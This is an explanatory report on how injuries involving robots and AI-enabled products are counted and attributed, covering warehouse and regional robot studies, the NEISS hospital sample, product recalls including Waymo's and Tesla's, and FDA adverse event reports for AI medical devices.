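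The researchers suspected that robots had sped up the remaining human work, and they tested this by combining three comparisons: robotic warehouses with traditional ones, peak periods such as Prime Day with ordinary ones, and sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts and fractures. Sprains and strains in particular rose more at robotic warehouses during the busiest periods. A faster pace explains this pattern well. Busy seasons, which can raise injuries everywhere, do not explain it, and neither do any year-round differences between robotic warehouses and others. The team also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), people at robotic sites found the work less exhausting but sometimes had to pick items two to three times as fast.

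The drop in severe injuries calls for more caution, because whether an injury counts as severe depends partly on what the employer does. A picker's sore ankle counts as severe if she stays home, but as non-severe if her manager gives her a seated packing job the next morning. If robotic warehouses had more light work to offer, some injuries would have been recorded as non-severe without being any milder. The evidence about sprains and strains is more reliable because it depends on the type of injury, not the days lost.

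Other figures for Amazon conflict. Engadget reported that Reveal, an investigative news outlet, found a 50 percent higher rate of serious injuries at warehouses with robots from 2016 to 2019. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of all recordable injuries and of lost-time injuries in 2022. The two comparisons cover different years and may define injuries differently. If Reveal's "serious" injuries included those that led to restricted work, many of them would count as non-severe in the academic study. Neither comparison, as reported, adjusts for other differences between the sites, so the academic estimates are a better guide to the robots' effect on injuries.

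### Regions with more and fewer robots

Economists have also compared whole regions. A direct comparison would be misleading, because firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect injuries, such as a boom in orders. The usual solution is to predict how many robots a region would get from its mix of industries. Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, did this for 33 US states using robot adoption in European countries that automated earlier:

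predicted exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the state's workers before automation × robots per worker in that industry in Europe)

If European carmakers add 20 robots per 1,000 workers, a state with 10 percent of its workers in carmaking gains two robots per 1,000 workers in predicted exposure, and a state with 1 percent gains 0.2. European purchases are unlikely to respond to events in an American state, which removes much of the problem. The method still fails if something else, such as competition from imports, changed injury rates in the car-making states at the same time.

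In these estimates, 10 percent more robot exposure lowers the rate of non-fatal injuries by 0.9 percent and raises the rate of deaths by 1.3 percent. For 1996 to 2010, that works out at about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year.

Layne found 41 robot deaths in 26 years. Both that count and the regional estimate of 42 could be right, because the estimate includes any death that became more likely as robots spread, even if no robot was nearby. Ang and colleagues found a significant rise in deaths whose source was tools, instruments and equipment, a group that includes hand tools and ladders, and took it as a sign that robots may be responsible. But at least 36 of Layne's 41 deaths had a machine or vehicle as their source, which is evidence against reading the 42 as people killed by robots. If the extra deaths are real, many probably came about indirectly, through changes in who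 does which work, or had another cause that the method did not control for.

The effect of robots on workplace deaths remains unsettled because studies, including European ones, have produced conflicting results. IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, a post by researchers on the robot industry federation's website, links the growth of robots in European industries between 2011 and 2019 to falls of 4.3 percent in death rates and 3.2 percent in injury rates. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* reports a safety benefit only in the economies its title describes.

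The evidence that robots reduce recorded non-fatal injuries is stronger. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. A one standard deviation increase in robot exposure, roughly a typical difference between areas, lowered injuries by about 1.2 cases per 100 workers a year. In an earlier version, Gihleb and colleagues estimated a drop of 16 percent overall and 28 percent in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors that had little exposure to robots. This supports the finding, because a general improvement in safety would have shown up in those sectors too. VoxDev reports a similar link between robots and safer work in Chinese cities.

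A region's injury rate can fall without anyone's job becoming safer. If a robot takes over a dangerous task and the worker who did it leaves, the rate falls even if everyone who remains faces the same risks as before.

### Sick leave in Norwegian factories

In *Sick of Robots*, Umblijs and Østbakken (2025) followed workers who stayed with their employers. They used Norwegian customs records to find the year each manufacturer first imported an industrial robot, then linked the firms to their employees' doctor-certified sick leave. For each import year, they compared workers at the firms that bought robots with workers at firms that did so at least five years later, and then pooled the comparisons, a method called stacked difference-in-differences. Later buyers make a better control group than firms that never buy robots, which may be quite different businesses.

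Sick leave followed similar trends in the two groups before the robots arrived. Afterwards, workers at the robotised firms took about 1.7 more days a year, an increase of 14 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned the import years at random, as it should if the robots were responsible. The table gives the extra days for each group, with a dagger marking statistically significant results.

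| Workers | All sick leave | Muscle and joint problems | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Engineers and technicians | 1.2† | 0.4 | 0.3† |
| Blue-collar | 2.7† | 1.5† | 0.2 |
| Blue-collar, routine tasks | 4.8† | 2.4† | 0.4 |

Routine workers had by far the largest increase, about half of it from muscle and joint problems. Collisions are an unlikely cause, because most of the robots probably stood in cages that these workers never entered. Umblijs and Østbakken suspect that work further down the production line became faster and more repetitive, which is similar to the explanation for Amazon's sprains. If a doctor signed a worker off with a bad shoulder, the sick-leave register would contain the shoulder problem but nothing connecting it to a robot elsewhere on the line.

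The paper attributes the rise in injury leave to engineers and technicians alone, and points to the maintenance staff who enter the cages. That would fit the deaths in Layne's study well, but the statistical evidence for singling out this group is weak. The estimate is statistically significant for engineers and technicians and not for office workers, but the difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance.

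The rise in Norwegian sick leave is compatible with the fall in recorded American injuries. Sick leave includes strain that builds up slowly, which an employer might never log as a work injury, and the Norwegian sample includes only people who kept their jobs. Sick leave also rose less at firms that bought robots after 2008 than at earlier buyers (1.3 days against 2.7), so newer robots or better-planned installations may do less harm.

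### Why comparisons cannot identify the part that failed

When a firm installs robots, it usually changes several other things too. An Amazon warehouse with robots also has a different layout, different tasks and higher targets, so a statistical comparison measures the combined effect of these changes. Ravindran and colleagues could separate out the pace of work to some extent because it varies with the season. They had no similar variation in the robots' navigation software, so they could not have distinguished injuries caused by a badly trained model from injuries caused by a worn wheel. Quite possibly nothing failed at all, since a robot that delivers shelves exactly as designed can still make a picker reach too fast for too long.

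The data on robots are no more specific. The Norwegian customs records show that a firm bought a robot but not how its software works. The regional studies use counts of reprogrammable manipulators with three or more axes, with or without AI, so they exclude carts that only drive.

Comparisons also need large numbers of cases. An AI fault that kills one worker every few years would not stand out from the normal variation in the death rate, but a keyword search could find such a death if the narrative included the word "robot".

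Researchers could isolate the effect of AI if they knew which software each site was running and when it changed. If a warehouse company sent a new navigation model to half its sites in March and the rest in September, researchers could compare injuries at the two groups of sites in the months between to see whether the new model was safer. The company would have the update dates and its own injury logs, but OSHA's public file doesn't include the dates.

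## Consumer injury samples, complaints and product recalls

Households don't generally keep injury logs. If a robot vacuum cleaner trips its owner, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) may learn about it from a hospital, a complaint or the manufacturer. Any of these reports can lead to a recall, as can a company's own tests before anyone is hurt.

### How a hospital sample turns one fall into ninety

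Suppose a robot vacuum's camera software fails to recognise a 72-year-old woman's feet, and the robot drives into her path. She trips over it and breaks her wrist. Her local hospital belongs to the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), the sample of hospitals that CPSC uses to estimate national injury totals. According to CPSC's *Coding Options*, hospitals must submit qualifying cases within five days. Each case has codes for the diagnosis, the body part, the place and up to three products, plus a short narrative.

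The CPSC divides hospitals into five groups and samples each group separately. A hospital's basic weight is the number of hospitals in its group divided by the number sampled from that group. The counts below come from the CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* (2025).

| Hospital group | Hospitals in the US | Hospitals in the sample | Basic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8.1 |
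| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33.1 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44.0 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26.0 |

The final weight also corrects for hospitals that fail to report and for changes in the number of emergency visits:

weight = basic weight × (sampled hospitals still eligible ÷ hospitals that reported that month) × visit adjustment

If 33 of the 43 small hospitals report in a given month and the visit adjustment is 1, each case from a small hospital has a weight of about 90, so the woman's fall adds about 90 injuries to the national estimate. The correction for missing hospitals matters because only 77 of the 100 sampled hospitals reported in 2024.

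This works well for common injuries. For 2024, CPSC estimated 295,067 injuries involving skateboards, scooters and hoverboards from 7,575 cases, or one case for every 39 injuries. At that ratio, a software fault that sent 100 people to emergency departments in a year would leave two or three cases in the sample, and possibly none, which is far too few for a national estimate. CPSC analysts also screen incoming cases for new hazards, so they might notice the pattern, but only if the narratives mentioned the fault.

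### Why the codes miss software

CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) has no variable for software or AI. The coder would most likely enter the woman's fall under product codes 0115 (vacuum cleaners) and 1807 (floors). A product code normally covers every variety of the product, so her robot vacuum shares a code with upright vacuums from the 1970s. When part of a product injures someone, coders enter the whole product. Batteries and chargers are exceptions and have their own codes, but software does not.

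NEISS counts injuries "associated with (not necessarily caused by)" a product, which is looser than any of the four tests of cause. The woman's fall would count in the same way if the robot had been switched off in its dock. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors were associated with an estimated 3.1 million injuries in 2024, though probably few of them were defective.

It can take years for even an easily recognized product to get a code. Hoverboards became a craze in the United States in 2015, and in July 2016 companies recalled about half a million of them because the batteries could catch fire. CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023) dates the hoverboard code, which also covers powered skateboards, to January 2020. Until then, coders entered hoverboards under "scooters/skateboards, powered", a category introduced in October 1998. The coded series therefore starts after the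 craze had passed, and counting hoverboard injuries during the craze required searching the narratives. Fitness trackers similarly shared a code with computers until 2017.

Hoverboards got a code as a new object that people could name, but AI may never get one this way because it is usually built into products that already have codes.

That leaves the narrative, which was limited to 142 characters until 2019 and is now limited to 400. On its *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* page, the CPSC advises researchers to search the narratives for anything without a code, such as eating while cycling. Under the coding manual, coders should include brand names and quote the medical record, but should not assume that a product was powered unless the record makes it clear. If the triage nurse wrote only "tripped over vacuum", the coder has no basis for adding that it was a robot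 vacuum.

Chatbots are even harder to find in NEISS data. If a man follows a chatbot's advice to mix two cleaning products and inhales the fumes, NEISS would record the cleaning products. The chatbot would appear only if he mentioned it and someone wrote it down. NEISS also excludes self-harm by anyone over 12 unless a firearm was involved, so it would miss most cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. It excludes injuries involving only cars or medical devices too, and most injuries at work.

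The CPSC can learn more by contacting the patient. Of about 450,000 product-related cases a year, it selects some 7,000 for investigation and completes about 750 investigations, or one for every 600 cases. Software is more likely to be recorded at this stage. In its *Accident Investigation Request Form* (2020) for battery fires, the agency asks investigators to collect the software versions on internet-connected devices.

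### The replacement for NEISS

The CPSC is replacing NEISS with NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully in effect by early 2027. In its July announcement, CPSC (2026) acknowledged that the old system covered roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments and had no hospitals in 14 states. NEISS-R will include 100 hospitals across all 50 states. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026) reports that the number of records will rise from about 400,000 to 2 million a year. A contractor will filter hospitals' electronic records automatically, and the CPSC plans to use AI to analyse them, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

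Five times as many records should make rare hazards easier to spot, since a fault with two or three cases in the old sample might have ten or more in the new one. Automatic processing may also reduce the tens of thousands of errors a year that Route Fifty attributes to the manual system. But it can't recover details that nobody wrote down, and the change of method will make it hard to compare injuries from before and after 2027.

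Hospitals also have to agree to take part. *Modernization or Misstep* (Griffin, 2026), a critique for the Consumer Federation of America, cites reporting that the CPSC pressed hospitals for the names and addresses of all emergency patients, though the agency has since confirmed that participation is voluntary. If many hospitals refuse, the sample could become less representative than its size suggests.

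Marsh, Derk and Hendricks report in *Nonfatal work-related injuries treated in hospital emergency departments in the U.S., 2012–2023* that NEISS-Work, a related sample of work injuries, stopped collecting data after 2023 for lack of funding. It used the same kind of hospital data and covered workers regardless of their employer's size or type, which made it a useful check on the employer survey. It could include a self-employed courier who crashed while rushing to meet an app's deadline.

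### Complaints and the company's duty to report

The woman with the broken wrist could also complain on SaferProducts.gov, the CPSC's public database, which opened in 2011. Consumers, health professionals and public agencies can file reports. To be eligible for publication, a report must identify the product and its maker, describe the harm or the risk of harm, and give an approximate date. The sender must also supply contact details, vouch for the report's accuracy and agree to publication, but does not have to say whether software was involved.

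The CPSC passes the report to the manufacturer, normally within five working days, and usually publishes it ten working days later. The manufacturer can add a comment or dispute the facts. The agency doesn't vouch for the accuracy of what it publishes, so a complaint shows only that someone blamed the product. The site also accepts reports of near misses. If the woman had grabbed a banister and stayed on her feet, she could still have reported the robot, but NEISS would not have recorded the incident.

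The manufacturer is much better placed to discover a software fault, since it may have logs from thousands of robots. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must all tell the CPSC about the defects and dangers described earlier, normally within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that they exist. A company that is unsure can take up to ten working days to investigate. A manufacturer that finds from its logs that the vision model often misses feet may therefore have to report before anyone complains, and it has to judge for itself whether the fault is serious enough to report.

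The scope of these rules is also unclear. US law defines a consumer product as an "article" or a component of one. That easily covers a robot vacuum and its software, but whether it covers a chatbot used through a website is debatable.

### Accident reports and Safety Gate in the European Union

The EU has required manufacturers to report accidents since its General Product Safety Regulation began to apply in December 2024. A manufacturer that learns of an accident must, without undue delay, use an online portal called the Safety Business Gateway to notify the authorities of the country where it happened. The duty covers deaths and serious effects on health, including temporary ones, so the woman's broken wrist would probably qualify, but a stumble without injury would not.

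The regulation describes these accidents as "caused by" a product but defines them as occurrences associated with its use. A cautious manufacturer would report the fall whatever the robot had done, while another might wait for evidence that the robot was at fault. The notification must identify the product and describe the circumstances, if known. It need not specify whether software played a part, and it goes to the authorities rather than into a public file.

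Safety Gate is the EU's public alert system for dangerous non-food products. When a national authority or a company acts against a product that poses a serious risk, the national authority sends an alert to the other countries, and the European Commission publishes a version of it. Each alert lists the type of risk, such as fire, choking or electric shock, and describes the defect in a few sentences.

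Those sentences can mention software. In 2019 Iceland issued an alert about a children's smartwatch, the ENOX Safe-KID-One, because strangers could use weaknesses in its app and server to locate a child or contact the child through the watch. The alert didn't require anyone to have been harmed, so it is a clear case of the defect test. Anyone looking for similar alerts has to search the descriptions, because the risk types describe what may happen to the user, not which part of the product failed.

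The regulation requires authorities and companies judging a product's safety to consider, where relevant, its cybersecurity and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". That gives them a reason to investigate a robot's learned behaviour, but there is no field for counting what they find.

### The cause fields in four recall systems

Recall systems differ in how much they record about causes. The table compares Safety Gate with the US systems for consumer products, vehicles (run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA) and medical devices (Food and Drug Administration, FDA).

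| System | Where the cause appears | Category for software | Category for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer products | Text describing the hazard | No | No |
| US vehicles | Text describing the defect and its cause, plus the component | Yes, for some components | No |
| US medical devices | A category of root cause, plus text giving the reason | Yes, several | No |
| EU Safety Gate | Text describing the defect, plus the type of risk | No | No |

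A CPSC recall notice gives the hazard, the number of units sold, the remedy and the incidents the company knows about. For the robot vacuum, the notice might describe the hazard as "the vacuum can move unexpectedly, posing a fall hazard", which would be accurate whether the cause was a vision model or a sticking wheel. The remedy can reveal more about the cause, because a company that offers a software update presumably believes that software was involved. But an update may only work around a mechanical fault, for instance by making the robot drive more slowly.

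FDA data are the easiest to analyse because each recall has a standard root cause. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports 42 causes in use, six of them about software. They include "software design" and "software change control", but none is for a badly trained model or unsuitable training data. The manufacturer is the main source of the conclusion about the cause, and the FDA's role is to check that it makes sense.

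### A recall of automated driving software

US carmakers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed its first recall in February 2024 and gave an unusually informative account of the defect.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was injured and the damage was minor. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. It corrected the software, installed the new version across the fleet between 20 December and 12 January, and then recalled the earlier version, which had been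 on 444 vehicles.

This description identifies the function that failed (prediction), the situation that exposed the failure, and the mistake. Few injury records are nearly as detailed. It still doesn't explain why the prediction was wrong. The software might have been trained on too few examples of towed vehicles, which would be a failure of a learned model, or engineers might have written a rule that a towed vehicle points the way it travels, which would be an ordinary programming error. A regulator trying to prevent a repeat would want to know which it was.

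Two collisions led to the recall, but its recorded size is 444, the number of vehicles with the software. If Waymo had run 4,000 cars, the same two collisions would have produced a recall nine times as large. The cars did not have to go to a workshop, and they had already stopped using the old software by the time the public heard of the recall.

Other recalls of driving software mainly concern how drivers use it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. The stated defect was that Autosteer's controls for keeping drivers attentive might not be enough to prevent misuse. A count of "AI recalls" that included both the Tesla and Waymo cases would combine quite different failures.

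### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices have the best statistics, because the FDA publishes a list of devices that use AI and researchers can match this list against the recall database. But the FDA updates the list by hand and irregularly, and no product code identifies AI devices. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows, usually without a clinical study, that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

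Chen and colleagues compared 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices. Software causes accounted for 46 percent of the AI recalls and 9 percent of the others.

| Root cause | AI devices | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 (42%) | 3,103 (7%) |
| Other software causes | 7 (4%) | 612 (1%) |
| Device design | 13 (8%) | 6,207 (14%) |
| Still under investigation by the firm | 37 (23%) | 4,011 (9%) |
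| All remaining causes | 37 (23%) | 29,167 (68%) |

Software may well account for more than 46 percent of AI device recalls, because the cause of nearly a quarter of them was still under investigation. Excluding those recalls, the share is 60 percent.

Some of this difference is to be expected, because every AI device runs on software, while the other group includes products such as bandages and hip implants that have none. A fairer comparison would be with devices that use software without AI. Chen and colleagues did assemble a group of software-related recalls, in which 39 percent had a software cause. But they found many of these recalls by searching for the word "software" in fields that included the root cause, which guarantees a high share. The study therefore shows that AI devices often fail because of software, but leaves open whether AI makes software fail more often.

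*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at 950 AI devices, of which 60 had been recalled by November 2024. It counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, giving 182 events, or about three for each recalled device. The largest group was diagnostic or measurement errors, with 109 events. Another 27 events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which are less likely to be related to the AI.

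#### Timing after clearance

Of the 182 events, 79 (43 percent) happened within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues said this was about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices, and took it as a sign that the clearance process may overlook early failures of AI. Part of the difference could arise because many AI devices were cleared only recently and haven't been on sale long enough to have later recalls.

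The study's survival curve, which allows for this, still supports the main point. Within one year, 3.4 percent of devices had a first recall, rising to 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five. The yearly risk therefore falls from 3.4 percent in the first year to an average of about 1.6 percent over the next two years and 0.9 percent over the two after that. Only about 30 of the 950 devices had a recall in their first year, so the early recalls counted in the 43 percent came mostly from a small number of devices.

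#### The link to clinical validation

Lee and colleagues found that devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was one of the most important drivers of the recalls.

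In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link. They followed 903 devices to August 2024 and counted 43 that were recalled, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with published studies, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. The paper overstates this result when it concludes that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall". Its statistical method shrinks uncertain effects towards zero, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

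Dai also said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. That is weak evidence on its own, since hardly any AI devices go through them. *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (HealthDay, 2026) reports a study that could link only 2.5 percent of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Yet *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that 56 percent of 903 devices had a clinical performance study of some kind when they were cleared. The share of devices counted as validated depends heavily on what counts as validation, and a test on stored scans is far easier to run than a trial with new patients.

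Poor testing before sale probably does lead to some recalls, and both estimates support this. Neither study can rule out that less-tested devices differ in other ways, such as how many hospitals use them. The same problem affects the comparison of companies, in which publicly traded firms made 53 percent of the AI devices but had 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these firms to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that these firms sell more units, so more users can discover a fault. The study did not adjust for units in use.

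### Why recalls do not measure harm

The diagnostic and measurement recalls in the study by Lee and colleagues covered 935,063 units that might have had the fault. This count does not include how many patients were examined with each unit, how often the fault appeared or how many people received the wrong treatment. Researchers would need the number of scans and the results of follow-up examinations to calculate a rate of harm. Adverse event reports cover some of the injuries but not the number of scans.

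A recall can also follow a defect that has hurt nobody, as with the Icelandic smartwatch alert, while a product that regularly injures people may never be recalled. If a robot vacuum works as designed but is low, quiet and easy to trip over, its maker may see no defect to correct. NEISS would count the falls even though the vacuum was never recalled.

Software makes the recall count even less reliable, because a company can correct a fault without asking customers to return the product. The robot's maker could retrain the vision model and send it to every vacuum overnight. If the company decided that the old model had not created a substantial hazard, it would have no duty to report, and owners might see only a message about "improved navigation". The woman's fall would remain in NEISS under vacuum cleaners, with nothing to connect it to the update.

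Recall data can also miss fixes that companies make to their products. US medical device makers must report corrections made to reduce a risk to health, but they only have to keep their own record of other corrections. Lee and colleagues note that their study leaves out software updates not labelled as recalls. In September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating Tesla crashes into emergency vehicles, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of those vehicles. The next month, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall.

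Even when a company files a recall, the record may appear late. Waymo's May 2025 recall covered software that had driven cars into gates and chains, but the company had finished replacing that software in December 2024. A fall in the number of recalls could mean that driving software had improved, or that companies were fixing problems faster but reporting fewer of the fixes as recalls.

### The new Product Liability Directive

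A court case can also make a cause public. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that comes from a later update, or from the product's continued learning, if these are within its control.

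An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be hard for the woman with the robot vacuum, who has no access to its logs. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure because the technology is so complex, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

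Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts in these cases. Some judgments will probably give a more detailed account of how software injured someone than any recall notice does, though a company can avoid a published judgment by settling first.

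## Adverse event reports for AI-enabled medical devices

Suppose a program that checks mammograms marks nothing on a woman's scan, and the radiologist agrees that it looks clear. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was faintly visible on that scan. An adverse event report needs only a suspicion that the program contributed to this one patient's harm, while a recall would depend on someone finding a fault in the product. The FDA has long published adverse event reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

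### Who reports, and on what trigger

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report by law, and anyone else, including patients and doctors, can report voluntarily. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that user error and poor labelling can also be factors in a reportable event.

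The rule on deaths and injuries is a contribution test that is easy to meet, because the device only needs to be something that may have contributed to the harm. The malfunction rule is closer to the defect test, since it can apply even when nobody was hurt.

Even so, it's quite possible that nobody would report the missed tumour. The radiologist missed it too and may regard it as a human mistake. By the time of the diagnosis, the hospital may have no reason to check what the software marked more than a year earlier. Incidents are not always obvious because medical software is most likely to harm people indirectly, according to British guidance described in Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*. Manufacturers also send some reports late or incomplete. A study described in Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing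 when their products harm* (2026) found at least 12,000 events missing from the count as a result.

### What the form asks about the cause

The mandatory form combines a narrative with coded fields. FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* instructs hospitals and importers to choose four types of codes and manufacturers to choose seven. The three extra types concern the investigation, so only manufacturers code the cause.

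These codes include AI, unlike the FDA's root causes for recalls. In a worked example from a coding guide by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026), a program that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays misses a case in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care.

| Type of code | Who fills it in | Code in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | Everyone who must report | False negative result |
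| Component | Everyone who must report | Computer software |
| Signs and symptoms | Everyone who must report | Pneumonia |
| Health impact | Everyone who must report | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and treatment, and others |
| Type of investigation | Manufacturer | Review of event logs and of information from the hospital |
| Findings | Manufacturer | AI training or validation problem |
| Conclusion | Manufacturer | Cause traced to AI training or validation |

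In the example, the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. A hospital could not have discovered any of this from one X-ray and would have reported only a false negative result from computer software.

The code for the conclusion is also narrow. It covers only problems with the process or data used to train or validate the AI, according to the FDA definition given in CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*, an entry in a French catalogue of medical terms. If a well-trained model receives a blurred scan, or a doctor misreads its output, the manufacturer has to choose a different code. According to the FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, the agency no longer adds codes at manufacturers' request, so anyone who wants a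 new one has to ask the IMDRF. In the latest yearly revision, the IMDRF accepted 128 of 380 requested changes.

### Why a missed tumour is hard to call a malfunction

A program that detects 90 percent of tumours, as its maker promised, still misses one in ten. When it misses a patient's tumour, the maker can reasonably argue that nothing malfunctioned. Medtronic, for instance, warns in its product literature that the AI in its implanted heart monitors can misclassify real abnormal rhythms.

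Now suppose the hospital scans 200 women with tumours each year, so the program should miss about 20, and a software update raises the number to 30. Each of the 30 scans shows just an unmarked tumour. Only a comparison of miss rates before and after the update would reveal the problem, and a MAUDE report describes a single event. Babic and colleagues list several statistical failures of this kind. A model may do badly on patients unlike those in its training data, the mix of patients may change over time, or the model may work well on average but poorly for one group. The FDA developed its reporting system for hardware such as stents and hip implants, and Babic and colleagues argue that its usual malfunction categories fit none of these failures.

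People outside the company often don't know a device's expected miss rate. The FDA had cleared 691 AI devices by July 2023, and their public summaries gave the sensitivity (the share of real cases a device detects) for only 166, or 24 percent. The summaries of 323 devices omitted the study design. Only 195 documented a safety assessment, and only 42 listed potential risks to health. Readers of a report about a missed tumour can therefore seldom tell whether the miss was within the device's normal performance. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted only three devices whose makers or other researchers had measured outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

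The device problem codes do not separate AI errors from other wrong results. In FDA counts for all medical devices from June to October 2026, the most common code was for incorrect or imprecise results or readings, used about 250,000 times. That code could describe a misread scan or a faulty blood test. Reporters chose "computer software problem" 10,231 times and "no appropriate term available" 13,293 times.

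### Data, algorithm and use problems

The narratives show more clearly what goes wrong. From January 2015 to October 2021, MAUDE received at least 266 reports about 25 devices whose FDA documents or marketing confirmed that they used machine learning. Two investigators independently sorted the reports by the main problem each one described, then settled disagreements with the help of a third. The table shows the main groups.

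| Where the problem arose | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching the device | 218 (82%) | A scan stopped partway through |
| Processing inside the device | 28 (11%) | A program wrongly gave a reassuring estimate of blood flow in the heart |
| What the user entered | 11 (4%) | A user moved a radiotherapy target with an accidental click |
| What the user relied on the device for | 7 (3%) | A person having a heart attack trusted a "normal" reading from a home heart monitor |

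In 203 of the 218 reports in the first row, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical trouble such as a broken part or an arm that moved without a command. A machine without AI could have failed in the same way. Only 15 reports described flawed data, such as a scan on which a known lesion was barely visible, which can lead a sound algorithm to a wrong answer. The first row therefore does not show that bad data is the main weakness of medical AI.

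Algorithm errors accounted for 25 reports. In the blood flow case, the patient had recently had a heart attack and the program found no significant narrowing of the arteries. A second analysis of the same patient gave much worse values, and doctors performed an emergency procedure. It is unclear from the report whether the first result delayed the procedure.

Problems with use were rare but much more often harmful than problems with the device. Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 reports about use (56 percent) and 33 of the 248 about the device (13 percent), so harm was 4.2 times as likely in reports about use (95 percent confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The reporting rules may explain part of this difference. Manufacturers must report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, but a user's harmless mistake is not a malfunction, so most such mistakes probably never reach MAUDE.

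Whether an event is a use error or an algorithm error is also partly a matter of opinion. Five people had a heart attack while their home monitor reported a normal heart rhythm, and at least one of them put off going to hospital because of the reading. The manufacturer called these use errors, since the label says that the device cannot detect heart attacks. The readings may well have been correct, because the rhythm can stay normal during a heart attack. These events probably fail the defect test, but the one in which the user delayed care meets the contribution test, because the reading, even if correct, led to a dangerous decision.

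Two of the 266 reports described deaths, but neither clearly linked a death to an algorithm. In the first, a user had replaced an ultrasound machine's recommended settings, and the scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. The second was an anonymous complaint that insulin dosing software lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively, but the manufacturer could not confirm the events described.

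### A few products supply most of the reports

Other searches of MAUDE have used longer lists of devices and found more reports, and most of those reports also concern malfunctions.

| Reports received | Devices on the list | Reports | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to October 2021 | 508 | 266 | 238 | 25 | 1 |
| 2010 to 2023 (Babic and colleagues) | 823 | 943 | 857 | 84 | 2 |
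| Up to November 2024 | 691 | 489 | 458 | 30 | 1 |

The first row has one death instead of two because the FDA's data list the insulin complaint under "other". The two deaths in the second row are even weaker evidence. Both patients used the same blood glucose monitor, and neither report indicated that it had played a part.

The totals differ partly because it is hard to establish which reports concern AI. MAUDE has no field that identifies them, and few reports carry the clearance number that would link them to a device on the FDA's list. Researchers who search by name instead can pick up products that do not use AI. The search in the first row returned 11,848 results for a single device, which the investigators excluded because they could not confirm that it used machine learning. Those results would have outnumbered all the others by more than 40 to 1.

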